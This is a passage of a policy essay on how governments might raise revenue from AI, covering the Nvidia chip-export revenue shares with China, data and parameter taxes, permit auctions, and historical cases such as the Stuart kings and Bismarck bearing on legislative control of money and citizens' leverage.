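The US government has sold permission to export AI chips to China, which is worth much more than a web address. It has restricted exports of advanced chips there since 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales to China. Late that year Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

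Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress on 1 December 2026 that Trump first asked for 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump decided on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang called access to China "a big gift" and said Nvidia would also pay 25% on its newer Blackwell chips if the government asked.

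The 15% deal had a legal problem, because the US Constitution bans taxes on exports. The government may charge exporters for a service, but in 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that a harbour charge based on the value of the cargo was a tax and could not apply to exports. A 15% share of revenue is even less related to the cost of processing a licence than cargo value is to the cost of harbour services. A 2018 law on export controls also forbids fees for considering licence applications.

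Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, seems to have seen the problem. In *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026), Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says Teter told investigators he had warned the company that direct payments had no legal or constitutional basis. The administration then devised a 25% tariff. *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Meeks called the H200 arrangement a workaround. Both reports give Meeks's version of closed-door testimony.

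The tariff can apply because Taiwanese factories make the chips. The administration requires H200s bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, and it charges 25% when they arrive. Formally, this is a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows, and it rests on a different law from the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in 2026.

A judge might still decide that a tariff on chips imported only to be re-exported amounts to an export tax. But somebody would have to sue, and American courts generally hear cases only from people harmed by the policy they are challenging. Nvidia has the best claim, but it wants permission to export the chips more than it wants a refund. That gives it a reason not to sue, which a worker who thinks a wage tax is illegal doesn't have.

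### How much has the chip deal raised?

The H20 deal can't have raised much. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the three months to October 2025, and 15% of that is $7.5 million.

The H200 could bring in more. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). Nearly 580,000 of them were Nvidia's. If each of those sold for $30,000, a price assumed here for illustration, a 25% share would come to about $4.4 billion.

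The US government can sell permission to export chips, but that permission is worthless if the Chinese government doesn't allow the imports. EconoTimes reported in November that an estimated 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China had not approved imports at scale.

Huang estimates that the Chinese market Nvidia has left is worth about $100 billion a year. A quarter of that would be $25 billion, less than 0.5% of US federal revenue. The arrangement was still in force in early December 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said these chips needed no further restrictions, and Meeks promised more hearings in January.

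### Charging for data as if it were oil

Andrew Leahey, a tax and technology lawyer, proposes charging AI companies for the human knowledge that their models learn from. He bases the charge on the severance taxes that American states collect when a company extracts oil or minerals. Leahey would charge for each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers inside a model, and put the money in a sovereign wealth fund. The rate would start at millionths or billionths of a penny, and each large model would bring in tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

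These figures are inconsistent. A rate of a millionth of a penny per parameter would raise $10,000 from a model with a trillion parameters. To raise $100 million from it, the rate would have to be a hundredth of a penny per parameter, 10,000 times as high.

The number of parameters is also a poor measure of how much human knowledge a company has used, because developers can reduce their tax by training a smaller model on more text. Alaska saves oil money partly because future Alaskans won't have the oil. Future citizens will still have the text that models learn from, so a data tax needs a different justification. The best one is probably fairness to the people who wrote the text, but then the money arguably belongs to them and not to the treasury.

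A government has a stronger claim to royalties on data it controls, such as health records, maps and court judgments. The accounting firm EY estimated in 2019 that a well-organised set of England's health records could be worth £5 billion a year to the National Health Service. That is under 0.5% of what the British government collects each year.

To earn a royalty, the government has to stop people from using the data for free, and the lost use can be worth more than the royalty. The United States used to sell images from its Landsat satellites, and sold about 25,000 in its best year. After it made them free in 2008, users downloaded about a million in a year. Farmers, scientists and companies gained far more than the government gave up. A government short of other revenue might have kept charging.

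### Auctioning permits to train or deploy AI

Governments raise much larger sums by auctioning radio spectrum. Britain sold five mobile phone licences in 2000 for £22.5 billion, about 2.5% of a year's national income. But the licences lasted 20 years, so they raised an average of only £1.1 billion a year.

A government could auction a fixed number of permits to train or sell the most powerful AI models, as governments do with radio licences. Companies would bid up to the profit they expected a permit to bring. Radio licences are scarce partly because signals on the same frequency interfere, whereas only the government's limit would make AI permits scarce, so it could influence their price by choosing how many to issue.

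Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI whatever the price, buying less when it rises. Nayebi's formula for profit margins implies that companies would bid up to $25 billion a year in total for four permits, or $50 billion for two. The government could therefore double its income from permits by halving their number, but customers would pay 50% more for the same work and get a third less of it. In practice, companies would bid less because they also have to recover the cost of developing their models.

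Customers pay more because fewer companies are competing, not because companies bid for permits. A company's bid doesn't change which price earns it the most, since the money is spent whatever it charges. An opposition politician would have trouble pointing to the extra cost to customers because it isn't listed on any bill or in any budget.

A government may have good reasons, especially safety, to let only a few companies train very powerful models. An auction could then be a fair way to choose among applicants who meet the safety rules. But if the government sold a 20-year permit for $10 billion and the model turned out to be dangerous, cancelling the permit would be expensive.

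### Licensing state-owned AI abroad

A state that owned a good model could license it to foreign companies, or use it to invent things and license the patents. Public laboratories already license inventions they made without AI. For example, Moderna paid the US National Institutes of Health $400 million for a technique it used in its Covid vaccine.

Patents are easier to license than models in one respect, because a customer with a copy of a model can secretly pass it on. But American and British courts have ruled that an AI system can't be the inventor on a patent, so a discovery an AI made with little human help might earn no royalties. Both kinds of licence also depend on foreign governments to enforce them.

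American owners of every kind of intellectual property, from films to software and drug patents, receive about $140 billion a year from abroad. If the federal government owned all that property, this income would equal 2.6% of its revenue.

| | Yearly income | Compared with US federal revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Leahey's tax, if 20 large models a year each paid $100 million | $2 billion | 0.04% |
| 25% of a $100 billion Chinese chip market | $25 billion | 0.5% |
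| Auction of four permits in a $100 billion AI market | Up to $25 billion | 0.5% |
| Auction of two permits in the same market | Up to $50 billion | 0.9% |
| All foreign payments for American intellectual property | $140 billion | 2.6% |

Licences, royalties and fees on AI would not free the US government from dependence on its taxpayers. A permit auction could become an important source of revenue if the AI market grew much larger. Auctioning two permits would bring in 40% of federal revenue if customers spent about $4.3 trillion a year on AI.

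### Why a government would keep permission scarce

A tax official usually gains when more people work, sell and invest. An official who sells permission may gain by turning people away:

**revenue = number of permissions × what each one is worth to its buyer**

A government can earn more from AI permits by granting fewer of them, because each new permit makes the existing ones less valuable. Similarly, Nvidia would pay nothing for permission to export chips if there were no general ban, so a government can sell exceptions only while the ban remains.

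Anguilla has no such reason to ration .ai addresses. One company's address doesn't make another's less valuable, so the government does best by selling as many as it can to anyone at a published price. Governments have an incentive to restrict sales mainly where buyers pay to have fewer rivals or to escape a ban.

A government that sells permission can also raise more by negotiating with each buyer separately. Suppose permission is worth $10 billion to one company, $4 billion to a second and $1 billion to a third. If the government charges everyone the same price, it can raise at most $10 billion, by selling only to the first. Separate deals could raise up to $15 billion.

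Separate deals also give companies a reason to please whoever grants the permission, and they can do that in ways other than paying the treasury. The Intellectualist reports that members of Congress are scrutinising Nvidia's $25 million donation towards Trump's White House ballroom. The donation may have had no effect on the chip decisions, but a company that paid a fixed tax under a published law would have less to gain from such a gift.

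English monarchs sold permission in this way. Elizabeth I and James I granted monopolies over goods such as starch and playing cards, often to courtiers. Parliament outlawed most monopolies in 1624 but left an exception for corporations. Charles I used that exception to sell a company control of soap-making, and the income helped him rule without Parliament from 1629 to 1640.

The chip deal fits the pattern in some ways. Trump and Huang settled the price between them, and the Commerce Department approved only about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. But officials worried about China's army would also have approved fewer chips than the companies wanted, and the January 2026 rule on these licences added security requirements. The revenue is also too small to explain the policy. Critics worry instead that the money led the government to approve too many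 chips. According to the Pentagon, some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, have ties to the Chinese military.

### The five tests

The legislature's role depends heavily on how each country sets up the charge, so the last column gives the likeliest arrangement.

| | Who bears the cost? | Who can withhold the money? | Does it grow with citizens' prosperity? | Do citizens notice it? | Must the legislature vote on it? |
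|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anguilla's .ai fees | Mostly foreign buyers | Buyers, by not renewing | No | Yes, on a small island | To spend the money |
| Share of chip sales to China | Nvidia, AMD and Chinese customers | The companies and the Chinese government | No | When Congress investigates | Not to set the rate |
| Tax on model parameters | AI companies, then users | Companies, by building smaller models | Weakly | Rarely | Yes, to create it |
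| Royalties on public data | AI companies, then users | Companies, by using other data | Weakly | If the records are about them | Perhaps not, if an agency sets the price |
| Auctioned AI permits | Users, through higher prices | A few bidders | If users are mainly at home | On the day of the auction | To create permits, but perhaps not to fix their number |
| State-owned AI licensed abroad | Foreign users | Foreign customers and governments | No | Rarely | Perhaps not, if an agency signs the contracts |

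The chip deal does worst on these tests. Foreigners and shareholders pay, better American schools would add almost nothing to the income, and Congress didn't vote on either the 15% or the 25%. Anguilla's fees do better only on the last two tests. Its House of Assembly votes each year on how to spend the money, and residents can easily learn how much comes in because the government announces the monthly totals at press conferences.

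## Who inside the government would control the AI money?

A government that no longer needs its taxpayers may still need its legislature. Norway's ministers, for example, can't spend from the oil fund without a vote in parliament. James II, who ruled England from 1685 to 1688, needed his taxpayers but not his legislature. He got most of his revenue from duties his subjects paid on goods such as wine, tobacco and beer, so his government's dependence share would have been high. But Parliament had granted him most of those duties for life, so he could rule without calling it into session.

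Citizens lose the most if a government escapes both kinds of dependence, because then neither they nor their representatives have any money to withhold.

### Two votes on money

The power of the purse includes both the vote to raise money and the vote to spend it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Power of the Purse* cites a separate clause of the US Constitution for each. Bills to raise revenue must start in the House, and no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation. According to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, the framers gave Congress both powers because they had seen English kings spend much as they liked once they had the money.

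Each kind of AI revenue could avoid different votes:

- **A new tax** on tokens or compute needs both votes.
- **An existing corporate tax** can collect far more from AI companies without a new vote, but the government still needs an appropriation to spend the money.
- **Income from state-owned computing, shares or permits** needs no tax vote. It also avoids regular spending votes if the law lets an agency keep what it earns.
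- **A payment that a president negotiates with a company** may avoid both votes, if the company itself spends the money on projects that the president chooses.

### The kings who stopped calling Parliament

When the English monarchy returned in 1660, Parliament meant to give Charles II about £1.2 million a year. It granted him customs duties for life, along with excise duties on drinks such as beer. For years these taxes brought in less than Parliament had intended, and Charles had to keep asking for more. Then trade grew, and by the early 1680s his ordinary revenue was about £1.3 million a year. It rose without a new vote in Parliament because the same duties applied to more goods, much as South Korea's corporate tax now applies to much larger chip profits.

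Charles also had money from Louis XIV of France, who in 1681 secretly promised him about £385,000 over three years. Charles dissolved Parliament that March and never called another before his death in February 1685, although a law of 1664 required one at least every three years.

Historians dispute how much the French money mattered. An older account in the Modern History Library describes Charles II as dependent on France but not servile, because he extorted support from Louis XIV. C. D. Chandaman, who reconstructed the royal accounts in *The English Public Revenue 1660–1688* (1975), gave more weight to the growth of customs and excise. His view is more convincing, although the subsidy was worth about a tenth of Charles's ordinary revenue, which could still determine whether a king in debt had to call Parliament.

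The customs grant ended when Charles died, but James II kept collecting the duties for more than three months, until a new Parliament granted them to him. In *The History of England from the Accession*, the Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay says that James had no legal right to them. An introduction to the Treasury's records on British History Online argues instead that people of the time regarded the revenue as the king's by right and the grant as a formality.

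By the end of James II's reign, customs and excise granted for life yielded about £900,000 a year, according to Macaulay's figures, and the crown's hereditary income was £400,000 to £500,000. Extra duties that Parliament had granted for a few years brought the total to nearly £2 million. In November 1685 the Commons objected to James's appointment of Catholic army officers. He sent the members home, giving up £700,000 they were about to grant him, and never let them meet again. He kept a large army without their help until William of Orange invaded in 1688.

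Parliament was more careful with William. He wanted the customs revenue for life, but in 1690 Parliament granted it for only four years. Sir Joseph Williamson told the Commons that when princes had not needed money, they had not needed Parliament. The Bill of Rights of 1689 had already made it illegal for the crown to raise money without Parliament's consent.

Parliament has met every year since 1689, but historians disagree about whether the settlement was the main reason. William was fighting France, and his government spent over £5 million a year, so he would have needed Parliament even if it had granted him the customs revenue for life. The war explains the yearly meetings of the 1690s better than the settlement does. Granting the customs for only a short term mattered more after peace came in 1697, because the crown still couldn't cover its expenses without Parliament.

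### Bismarck spends without a budget

Prussia's constitution of 1850 required an annual budget law, but it also let the government go on collecting existing taxes until a new law changed them. The elected chamber could therefore refuse to approve spending but could not stop the revenue.

In September 1862 Prussia's lower chamber struck out the money for King Wilhelm's army reforms by 308 votes to 11. The king was ready to keep collecting taxes as if the budget had passed, according to EBSCO's history of the dispute, and he appointed Otto von Bismarck to lead the government. Bismarck argued that the constitution had a gap, because it required the king and both chambers to agree on a budget but provided no rule for when they didn't, and that the king could therefore decide. Bismarck governed without an approved budget for four years.

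In January 1864 the Prussian chamber refused Bismarck a loan of 12 million thalers for a war against Denmark. He fought it anyway, using surplus tax revenue and the state's cash reserve. By 1865 he was preparing for a possible war with Austria and needed more money.

Bismarck found some of the money in a railway contract. Prussia had guaranteed the Cologne-Minden Railway a minimum return, and in exchange could buy a certain number of its shares at face value. By August 1865, The Spectator reported, the state could pay 100 thalers for a share worth 240. The state was on course to own the whole line within about ten years, so the directors offered to pay it to give up its right to buy the shares. Bismarck's opponents said such a deal needed the chamber's approval, but The Spectator thought the objection was "not worth much".

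The Spectator put the payment at £4.5 million, about 30 million thalers. Historians usually put it at 13 million thalers, part of it in new shares. The larger figure probably includes money that the state had set aside for its guarantee and could now spend. According to German History in Documents and Images, the law that ended the dispute allowed the government to spend up to 154 million thalers in 1866. The deal was worth between 8% and 20% of a year's spending.

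How much Bismarck owed to such deals is also debatable. *Bismarck's Banker* (Brackman, 2021) summarises the historian Fritz Stern's account of Gerson von Bleichröder, who handled the finances of both Bismarck and Prussia. It credits Bleichröder with making it possible to finance three wars without parliamentary funding. That is an overstatement for the third war, against France in 1870, because a parliament voted 120 million thalers for it. Even in 1866, ordinary taxes paid for most of what the government did. The railway money mattered because Bismarck could get it quickly, in cash, when parliament would not let him borrow.

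Prussia also had older ways of raising money outside the budget. In *Sovereign Debt Issuance and the Transformation of the Monetary Architecture in Prussia*, Murau (2023) describes the Seehandlung, a state trading house and bank, as an off-balance-sheet agency that had started Prussia's borrowing during the Napoleonic Wars.

After defeating Austria in 1866, Bismarck asked parliament to approve the spending of the previous four years, and it did, with the elected chamber voting 230 to 75 in favour. Many historians see this as a surrender by the liberals. Others point out that Bismarck had just won a war and still asked for a vote, which conceded that he had needed one. Both readings fit the facts, but the vote could not stop the spending because the money was already spent.

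### The rules in the United States

American law is meant to close both gaps, but the Supreme Court has held that the Appropriations Clause doesn't cover funds until someone deposits them in the Treasury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*. If no other law applied, an official could bypass Congress by spending a payment before depositing it.

Congress addressed control of government receipts in 1849, in what is now the Miscellaneous Receipts Act. The current text, *31 USC 3302*, requires an official who receives money for the government from any source to deposit it in the Treasury "as soon as practicable without deduction for any charge or claim". The Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 74* explains that this keeps the executive from sending receipts straight to the agencies that collect them. The later Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials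 to spend money without an appropriation or other legal authority.

Congress has made exceptions to the deposit rule for agencies that may accept gifts or keep fees. It is also unclear when the rule covers money that no official handles. Just Security's *How to End the Shadow Budget* explains that government lawyers treat money as received if the government effectively controls how someone else spends it, but they disagree about what counts as control. The Justice Department's lawyers allow a settlement that sends money to a third party, provided the government keeps no control over the money afterwards. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, looks more broadly at the government's practical influence. Officials who break the deposit rule can lose their jobs but face no criminal penalty under it.

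Congress doesn't vote every year on most federal spending. In fiscal 2022, nearly two thirds of the budget needed no periodic appropriation. A standing appropriation lets the government spend for a stated purpose until Congress changes the law. Congress has covered interest on the national debt this way since 1847, according to the National Constitution Center, and it usually does the same for benefits such as Social Security.

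That figure comes from Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America, Ltd* (2024), the most important recent Supreme Court case on how far Congress can give up its yearly vote on spending. The bureau, which protects borrowers and other customers of financial companies, gets its money from the earnings of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Its director decides how much it needs, up to a limit that was $734 million in fiscal 2022. Groups representing payday lenders argued that this arrangement was not a real appropriation.

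The Court ruled for the bureau by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and a purpose. It needs no end date, because the Constitution sets a time limit (two years) only on money for the army. The first Congress had also let the Post Office and the customs service fund themselves from the fees they collected.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought history supported the opposite conclusion. The Post Office had to hand its surplus to the Treasury, whereas the bureau had kept and invested nearly $340 million. Alito wrote that the bureau had "a degree of financial autonomy that a Stuart king would envy". He argued that the majority's reasoning would allow Congress to let the executive draw as much as it wanted from any source, for any permissible purpose, for ever.

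Thomas had good evidence that early Congresses made open-ended grants. But Alito's warning matters more for AI revenue, because the majority's test doesn't depend on the amount of money. Other parts of the Constitution might limit a much larger grant, but the Court didn't identify any.

The comparison with the Stuarts is still unfair in one respect. James II could stop Parliament from meeting, while Congress can meet and change the bureau's funding whenever it has the votes. In 2025 Congress cut the limit on that funding by almost half.

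### Why Britain is different

Britain's Parliament also votes separately on taxes and spending, and standing laws cover debt interest and judges' pay. But the ministers who ask for money normally lead the majority that votes on it, and only ministers can propose new spending. The House of Commons last rejected one of their spending requests in 1919, when it refused to fund a bathroom for the Lord Chancellor.

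British Members of Parliament can remove a government with a vote of no confidence, as they did in 1979, however much revenue it has. Congress can't dismiss a president over a policy, and Prussia's chamber couldn't dismiss Bismarck, so both relied more on their control over money. AI revenue that bypasses the budget would therefore take more power from the legislature in a presidential system, such as the United States or South Korea, than in Britain, where a government with a large majority could already vote itself the money.

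### Following $100 billion through the rules

Suppose the US government receives $100 billion a year from AI, about 1.9% of its fiscal 2026 revenue.

If the money comes from a new tax, both chambers of Congress have to pass the tax. The money then goes to the Treasury, where it can reduce borrowing or help pay for benefits that have standing appropriations. The president can't spend it on anything new without an appropriation, so 218 of the 435 House members could block new spending by voting no. Ending the tax would be harder if the president wanted to keep it, because repeal would then take two thirds of both chambers, and 34 of the 100 senators could prevent that.

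A public fund holding $2 trillion in shares could also provide the $100 billion by paying out 5%. Under an arrangement like the one in Sanders's bill, Congress would vote on the spending every year. But Congress could pass a single law that sends 5% of the fund each year to the Defense Department for AI systems other than the army's. That law would name a source and a purpose, so it would probably pass the Court's test. The money would then flow every year unless Congress acted. If the president vetoed a bill to stop it, Congress would need 290 House members and 67 senators to override the veto, whereas 218 House members could refuse a yearly request on their own.

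A negotiated payment is harder to control. If an AI company agrees to pay the Treasury $100 billion in return for export permission or tariff relief, the president has raised money without a tax vote, but still needs an appropriation to spend it. The payment may also be illegal, as the Tax Policy Center argued about the government's share of chip sales to China.

The company could instead promise to build $100 billion of power plants and data centres that the president selects. Japan made a similar promise in 2025, agreeing to invest $550 billion in projects chosen by President Trump in return for lower tariffs. Just Security argues that money under this much presidential control legally belongs in the Treasury. *Public Functions and Private Resources* (2026), a law review article, argues that a president can't use outside money to escape limits that Congress has set. A president can issue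 a pardon without staff or a budget, but enforcing laws and fighting wars require resources that Congress controls.

These arguments are persuasive, but somebody has to enforce them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that individual members of Congress generally can't sue over a law that weakens their power, and the company, like Nvidia, would have little reason to sue. Congress could refuse to pay for the staff who run the arrangement. In his dissent from the Court's 2026 tariff decision, Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested that method for limiting tariffs. But if the president refused to sign a spending bill with that condition, Congress would have to give way or let part of the government shut down.

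The table shows what would happen if Congress did nothing.

| | Would the government get the $100 billion? | Could the president spend it on something new? |
|---|---|---|
| New AI tax | No | No |
| Payout from an existing fund, with a yearly appropriation | Yes | No |
| Payout from an existing fund, with a standing appropriation | Yes | Yes, for the purpose in the law |
| Negotiated payment to the Treasury | Yes, unless a court stops it | No |
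| Company pays for projects the president picks | Not directly | In practice, yes |

### When protected funding helps

Yearly votes can also do harm. In the 2024 case, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that Congress had kept the consumer bureau out of the yearly process to protect it from the companies it regulates, which might otherwise persuade legislators to cut its budget. A regulator of AI companies would face the same danger from much richer companies. Long-term funding also lets an agency hire experts and plan beyond the next election. An agency with its own income can keep working when Congress fails to agree on a budget, as it did for 43 days in 2025.

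The bureau's later history weakens this argument. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents could fire its director at will. In February 2025 Russell Vought, whom Trump had made acting director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter. Congress had designed the funding to withstand later Congresses, but it turned out to depend on one presidential appointee. Alito had warned in his dissent that a president could use the threat of dismissal to decide how much the bureau took.

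The amount and purpose of protected funding matter too. A government could hardly fund itself with the consumer bureau's $734 million, about 0.01% of federal spending. The hypothetical AI income is more than 130 times the bureau's funding. After 1689, Parliament gave the crown money for life to run the royal household and civil government, but made the crown return regularly to ask for army funding. Kings overspent even that limited grant and claimed the right to use it as they pleased, and by 1782 Parliament had taken control of that money as well.

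## What arrangements would keep citizens' leverage if AI revenue became large?

A legislature that controls AI revenue can stop a president from misusing it, but legislators may need taxpayers' money as little as the president does. Several proposals would give citizens something of their own to withhold, or at least make the AI revenue harder for politicians to take.

### Paying the money out and taxing it back

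*Oil to Cash* (Moss, 2011) proposes that badly governed oil states pay oil revenue to all their citizens in equal, regular sums and then tax those payments like any other income. Politicians who wanted money for schools or soldiers would have to ask people to give some of it back. Moss also expects people to watch the oil industry more closely if theft and waste reduce their own payments.

The idea builds on a 2003 plan for Nigeria by the economists Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian. They wanted the constitution to give Nigerians equal shares of all the country's oil revenue, which they valued at about 43% of income per person. The government would then have had to fund itself from taxes. They rejected a savings fund because they expected officials to raid it. They also wanted people who didn't receive their share to be able to sue.

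Suppose a state with a lot of AI revenue pays each adult $10,000 a year and taxes back $4,000. Each adult seems to contribute $4,000 to the government. The table shows how much one person costs the state, depending on whether the state can stop paying someone who refuses the tax.

| | State can stop the payment | State can't stop the payment |
|---|---|---|
| The person pays the tax | $6,000 | $6,000 |
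| The person refuses | $0 | $10,000 |

Suppose the state pays each citizen $10,000 and collects $4,000 from each in tax. If it can stop paying people who refuse the tax, each refusal saves it $6,000, so a tax revolt would improve its finances. If it can't, each refusal costs it $4,000. The tax therefore gives citizens leverage, and belongs in the dependence share, only if they have a secure right to the $10,000.

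The state would probably deduct the $4,000 tax before paying, so nobody could refuse to pay it. People would end up with the same amount if the state kept $4,000 and handed out $6,000. But with a constitutional right to $10,000, citizens would keep all the money unless the legislature voted for the tax. Candidates could also campaign on cutting the tax, which everyone would see on their payment slip.

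There is little evidence on how this would work, because no country has adopted the full scheme. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed Alaska's dividend, wanted the state to have to "recoup those shares in taxes", but Alaska never brought back its income tax. A payment can also shrink in value without being cancelled. In 2010 Iran's government raised fuel prices and began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. It didn't increase the amount as prices rose, and by 2019 the payment was worth about $4. Citizens would be safer with a right to a share of revenue than with a right to a fixed sum.

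The case for paying out oil money also depends on how badly the government would spend it. Moss cites a survey in Chad which found that only 1% of the non-wage health money sent to regional administrations reached clinics. Rich democracies waste much less, so their citizens would give up more by taking cash instead of services. The scheme would also be expensive, since paying $10,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $2.7 trillion a year, half of federal revenue.

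Politicians would have to vote to give up control of this money. Moss thinks they are most likely to do so before the money arrives, while few powerful people depend on it. The US government could still do this with AI revenue, because it collects very little of it so far.

### Giving people the shares

A government may find it harder to take property than to cancel a payment. Universal Basic Capital would give everyone shares or other income-earning assets. In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels prefer it to a basic income because it spreads ownership instead of redistributing other people's income afterwards. They note that the richest 10% of Americans owned 93% of shares in 2024. According to Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, OpenAI's Sam Altman used to support a basic income but now wants people to have an ownership share. Gizmodo's *Bernie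 Sanders' New AI Bill Would Pay Americans $1,000 a Year* reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has told officials to study the idea.

Shares would largely solve the circularity problem. Someone with $200,000 of shares that pay 5% a year receives $10,000, and a 40% tax on that income raises the same $4,000 as before. But the government can't cut off the income without taking $200,000 of private property, for which the US Constitution requires compensation. Because the citizen owns the tax base, the government has a reason to care whether it grows.

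Giving every American adult $200,000 of shares would take $54 trillion, about three quarters of the US stock market. Current schemes are tiny by comparison:

- **Trump Accounts** give $1,000 to American children born from 2025 to 2028. At 5% a year after inflation, that grows to about $2,400 by age 18, enough to pay $120 a year.
- **Innovation Accounts**, which Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, proposes for adults, would start with $1,000 to $5,000 in a technology index fund, according to The News International's *New plan would let Americans share in AI gains through stock accounts* (2026). The larger sum could pay $250 a year.
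- **A data tax in California**, which Berggruen and Gardels discuss as a way to fund accounts, would have raised $434 million a year at a rate of 1%, based on 2021 data. That is about $14 for each adult in the state.

The form of ownership also affects how much a government could take back.

| | What could the government take? | What would make that difficult? | How else could people lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
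| Yearly cheque | All future payments, through a budget vote or veto | Angry voters, or a constitutional right | Inflation, if the amount is fixed |
| Locked account | The whole balance, or control over how people use it | Property law | Early withdrawals |
| Tradable share | Part of its value, through taxes on dividends, gains or wealth | Property law and millions of separate owners | By selling it |

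Locked accounts are vulnerable to seizure because a few managers hold everyone's money under rules that the government writes. Argentina's elected government took over about $30 billion of private pension savings in 2008. Two years later, Hungary's elected government told people that they would lose future state pension rights unless they moved their private pension accounts to the state, and about 97% complied. Savers can also empty the accounts themselves, as many Chileans did after their congress allowed three early withdrawals from pension funds in 2020 and 2021.

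If citizens receive tradable shares, they may sell them. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, which helped a small group of buyers gain control of valuable companies. A government could reduce this danger by paying dividends directly to citizens but forbidding them to sell their shares for several decades.

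Owning shares doesn't automatically give people much say over the companies. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. With a basic income, people can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A state fund also gives the government shareholder votes, and personal ownership gives those votes directly to citizens. But millions of small shareholders would struggle to coordinate, and Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a state fund might be better at this.

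They also imagine giving each citizen some equipment with a shut-off device, so that people could stop machines much as strikers withhold their labour. They present this "kill switch" mainly to illustrate strong control, and warn that a badly designed one would be extremely dangerous.

Vice President JD Vance also supports "pre-distribution", but seems to mean something different from Berggruen and Gardels, who use the word for spreading ownership. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vance opposes cash dividends because he thinks redistribution makes poor people subservient to the rich. He wants ordinary people to have "a seat at the bargaining table", which he compares to collective bargaining by workers. Workers have leverage because they can strike, so if AI did their jobs, the seat would give them little leverage unless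 it came with voting shares or legal powers.

### Keeping taxes the government could do without

A country with plenty of AI revenue could continue to tax everyone so that people keep watching how the government spends money. But citizens gain no leverage by threatening to withhold a tax the government doesn't need. For the tax to give them leverage, the government has to make itself depend on it, for example by limiting how much of its spending AI revenue can cover.

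Suppose the United States set that limit at 30% of spending. With spending of $7.40 trillion, it could use $2.22 trillion of AI revenue and would have to raise the other $5.18 trillion through taxes and borrowing. If AI brought in $4 trillion a year, the government would have to save $1.78 trillion of it, or about $6,600 for each adult. An opposition party could promise to hand that money out instead.

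Norway has resisted the temptation to cut taxes for decades, while Alaska and Anguilla cut theirs within a few years of a windfall. Switzerland offers some encouragement, because its federal government can levy income tax and value-added tax only for limited periods and must then ask voters for permission to continue. The two taxes supply nearly two thirds of federal revenue. In 2018, 84% of voters agreed to extend them until 2035, but they knew that the government needed the money.

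Britain's poll tax shows that a visible tax can give people a great deal of influence over politicians, who may respond by shifting to a less visible one. In 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government extended the tax, a flat local charge on almost every adult, from Scotland to England and Wales. Millions didn't pay, a protest in London turned into a riot, and the tax helped end Thatcher's time as prime minister. In 1991 the next government cut poll tax bills by £140 a person and paid for it by raising value-added tax, which is less visible, from 15% to 17.5%.

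Unneeded taxes would also make people poorer, and a cheaper method might hold their attention equally well. Paler's Indonesian experiment suggests that information about spending can have much of the same effect. A yearly statement showing each citizen's share of AI revenue and how it was spent would cost much less than a tax, but it might inform people without giving them any payment to withhold from the government.

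### Binding the money

Voters could instead restrict what politicians do with AI revenue. Since 1992, Colorado's constitution has placed a similar restriction on state revenue, which may normally grow only as fast as inflation and population combined. The state must refund any excess unless voters let it keep the money. If a country applied this rule to AI revenue that doubled from $100 billion to $200 billion while inflation and population growth totalled 3%, the government could keep $103 billion but would need voters' approval to keep the other $97 billion.

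Colorado's legislators have avoided part of the limit by creating "enterprises", public bodies whose fees don't count towards it. In 2020 voters responded by requiring referendums on large new enterprises. AI revenue would be especially easy to relabel, because a government could collect it as a tax, a licence fee, a dividend or payment for computing. A limit would work only if it covered all these forms.

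Earmarks, which reserve money for a particular purpose, need someone powerful to defend them. The World Bank helped finance Chad's oil pipeline on condition that a law reserve 80% of oil revenue for development and reducing poverty. After the pipeline was built, parliament changed the law to free money for other uses, including the army. Moss says the government faced no backlash because no influential group in Chad had an interest in sound management. Nigeria also set rules for spending and saving its oil money but rarely kept to them for long.

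Chad and Nigeria had weaker courts and elections than rich democracies, so their failures don't show that constitutional limits are useless. But even South Korea stopped giving schools a fixed share of tax revenue when the chip windfall made that share worth a very large amount. An earmark in the US Constitution would be much harder to remove, since an amendment needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states. It would also be hard to change when there was a good reason to, such as a war or a fall in the number of children.

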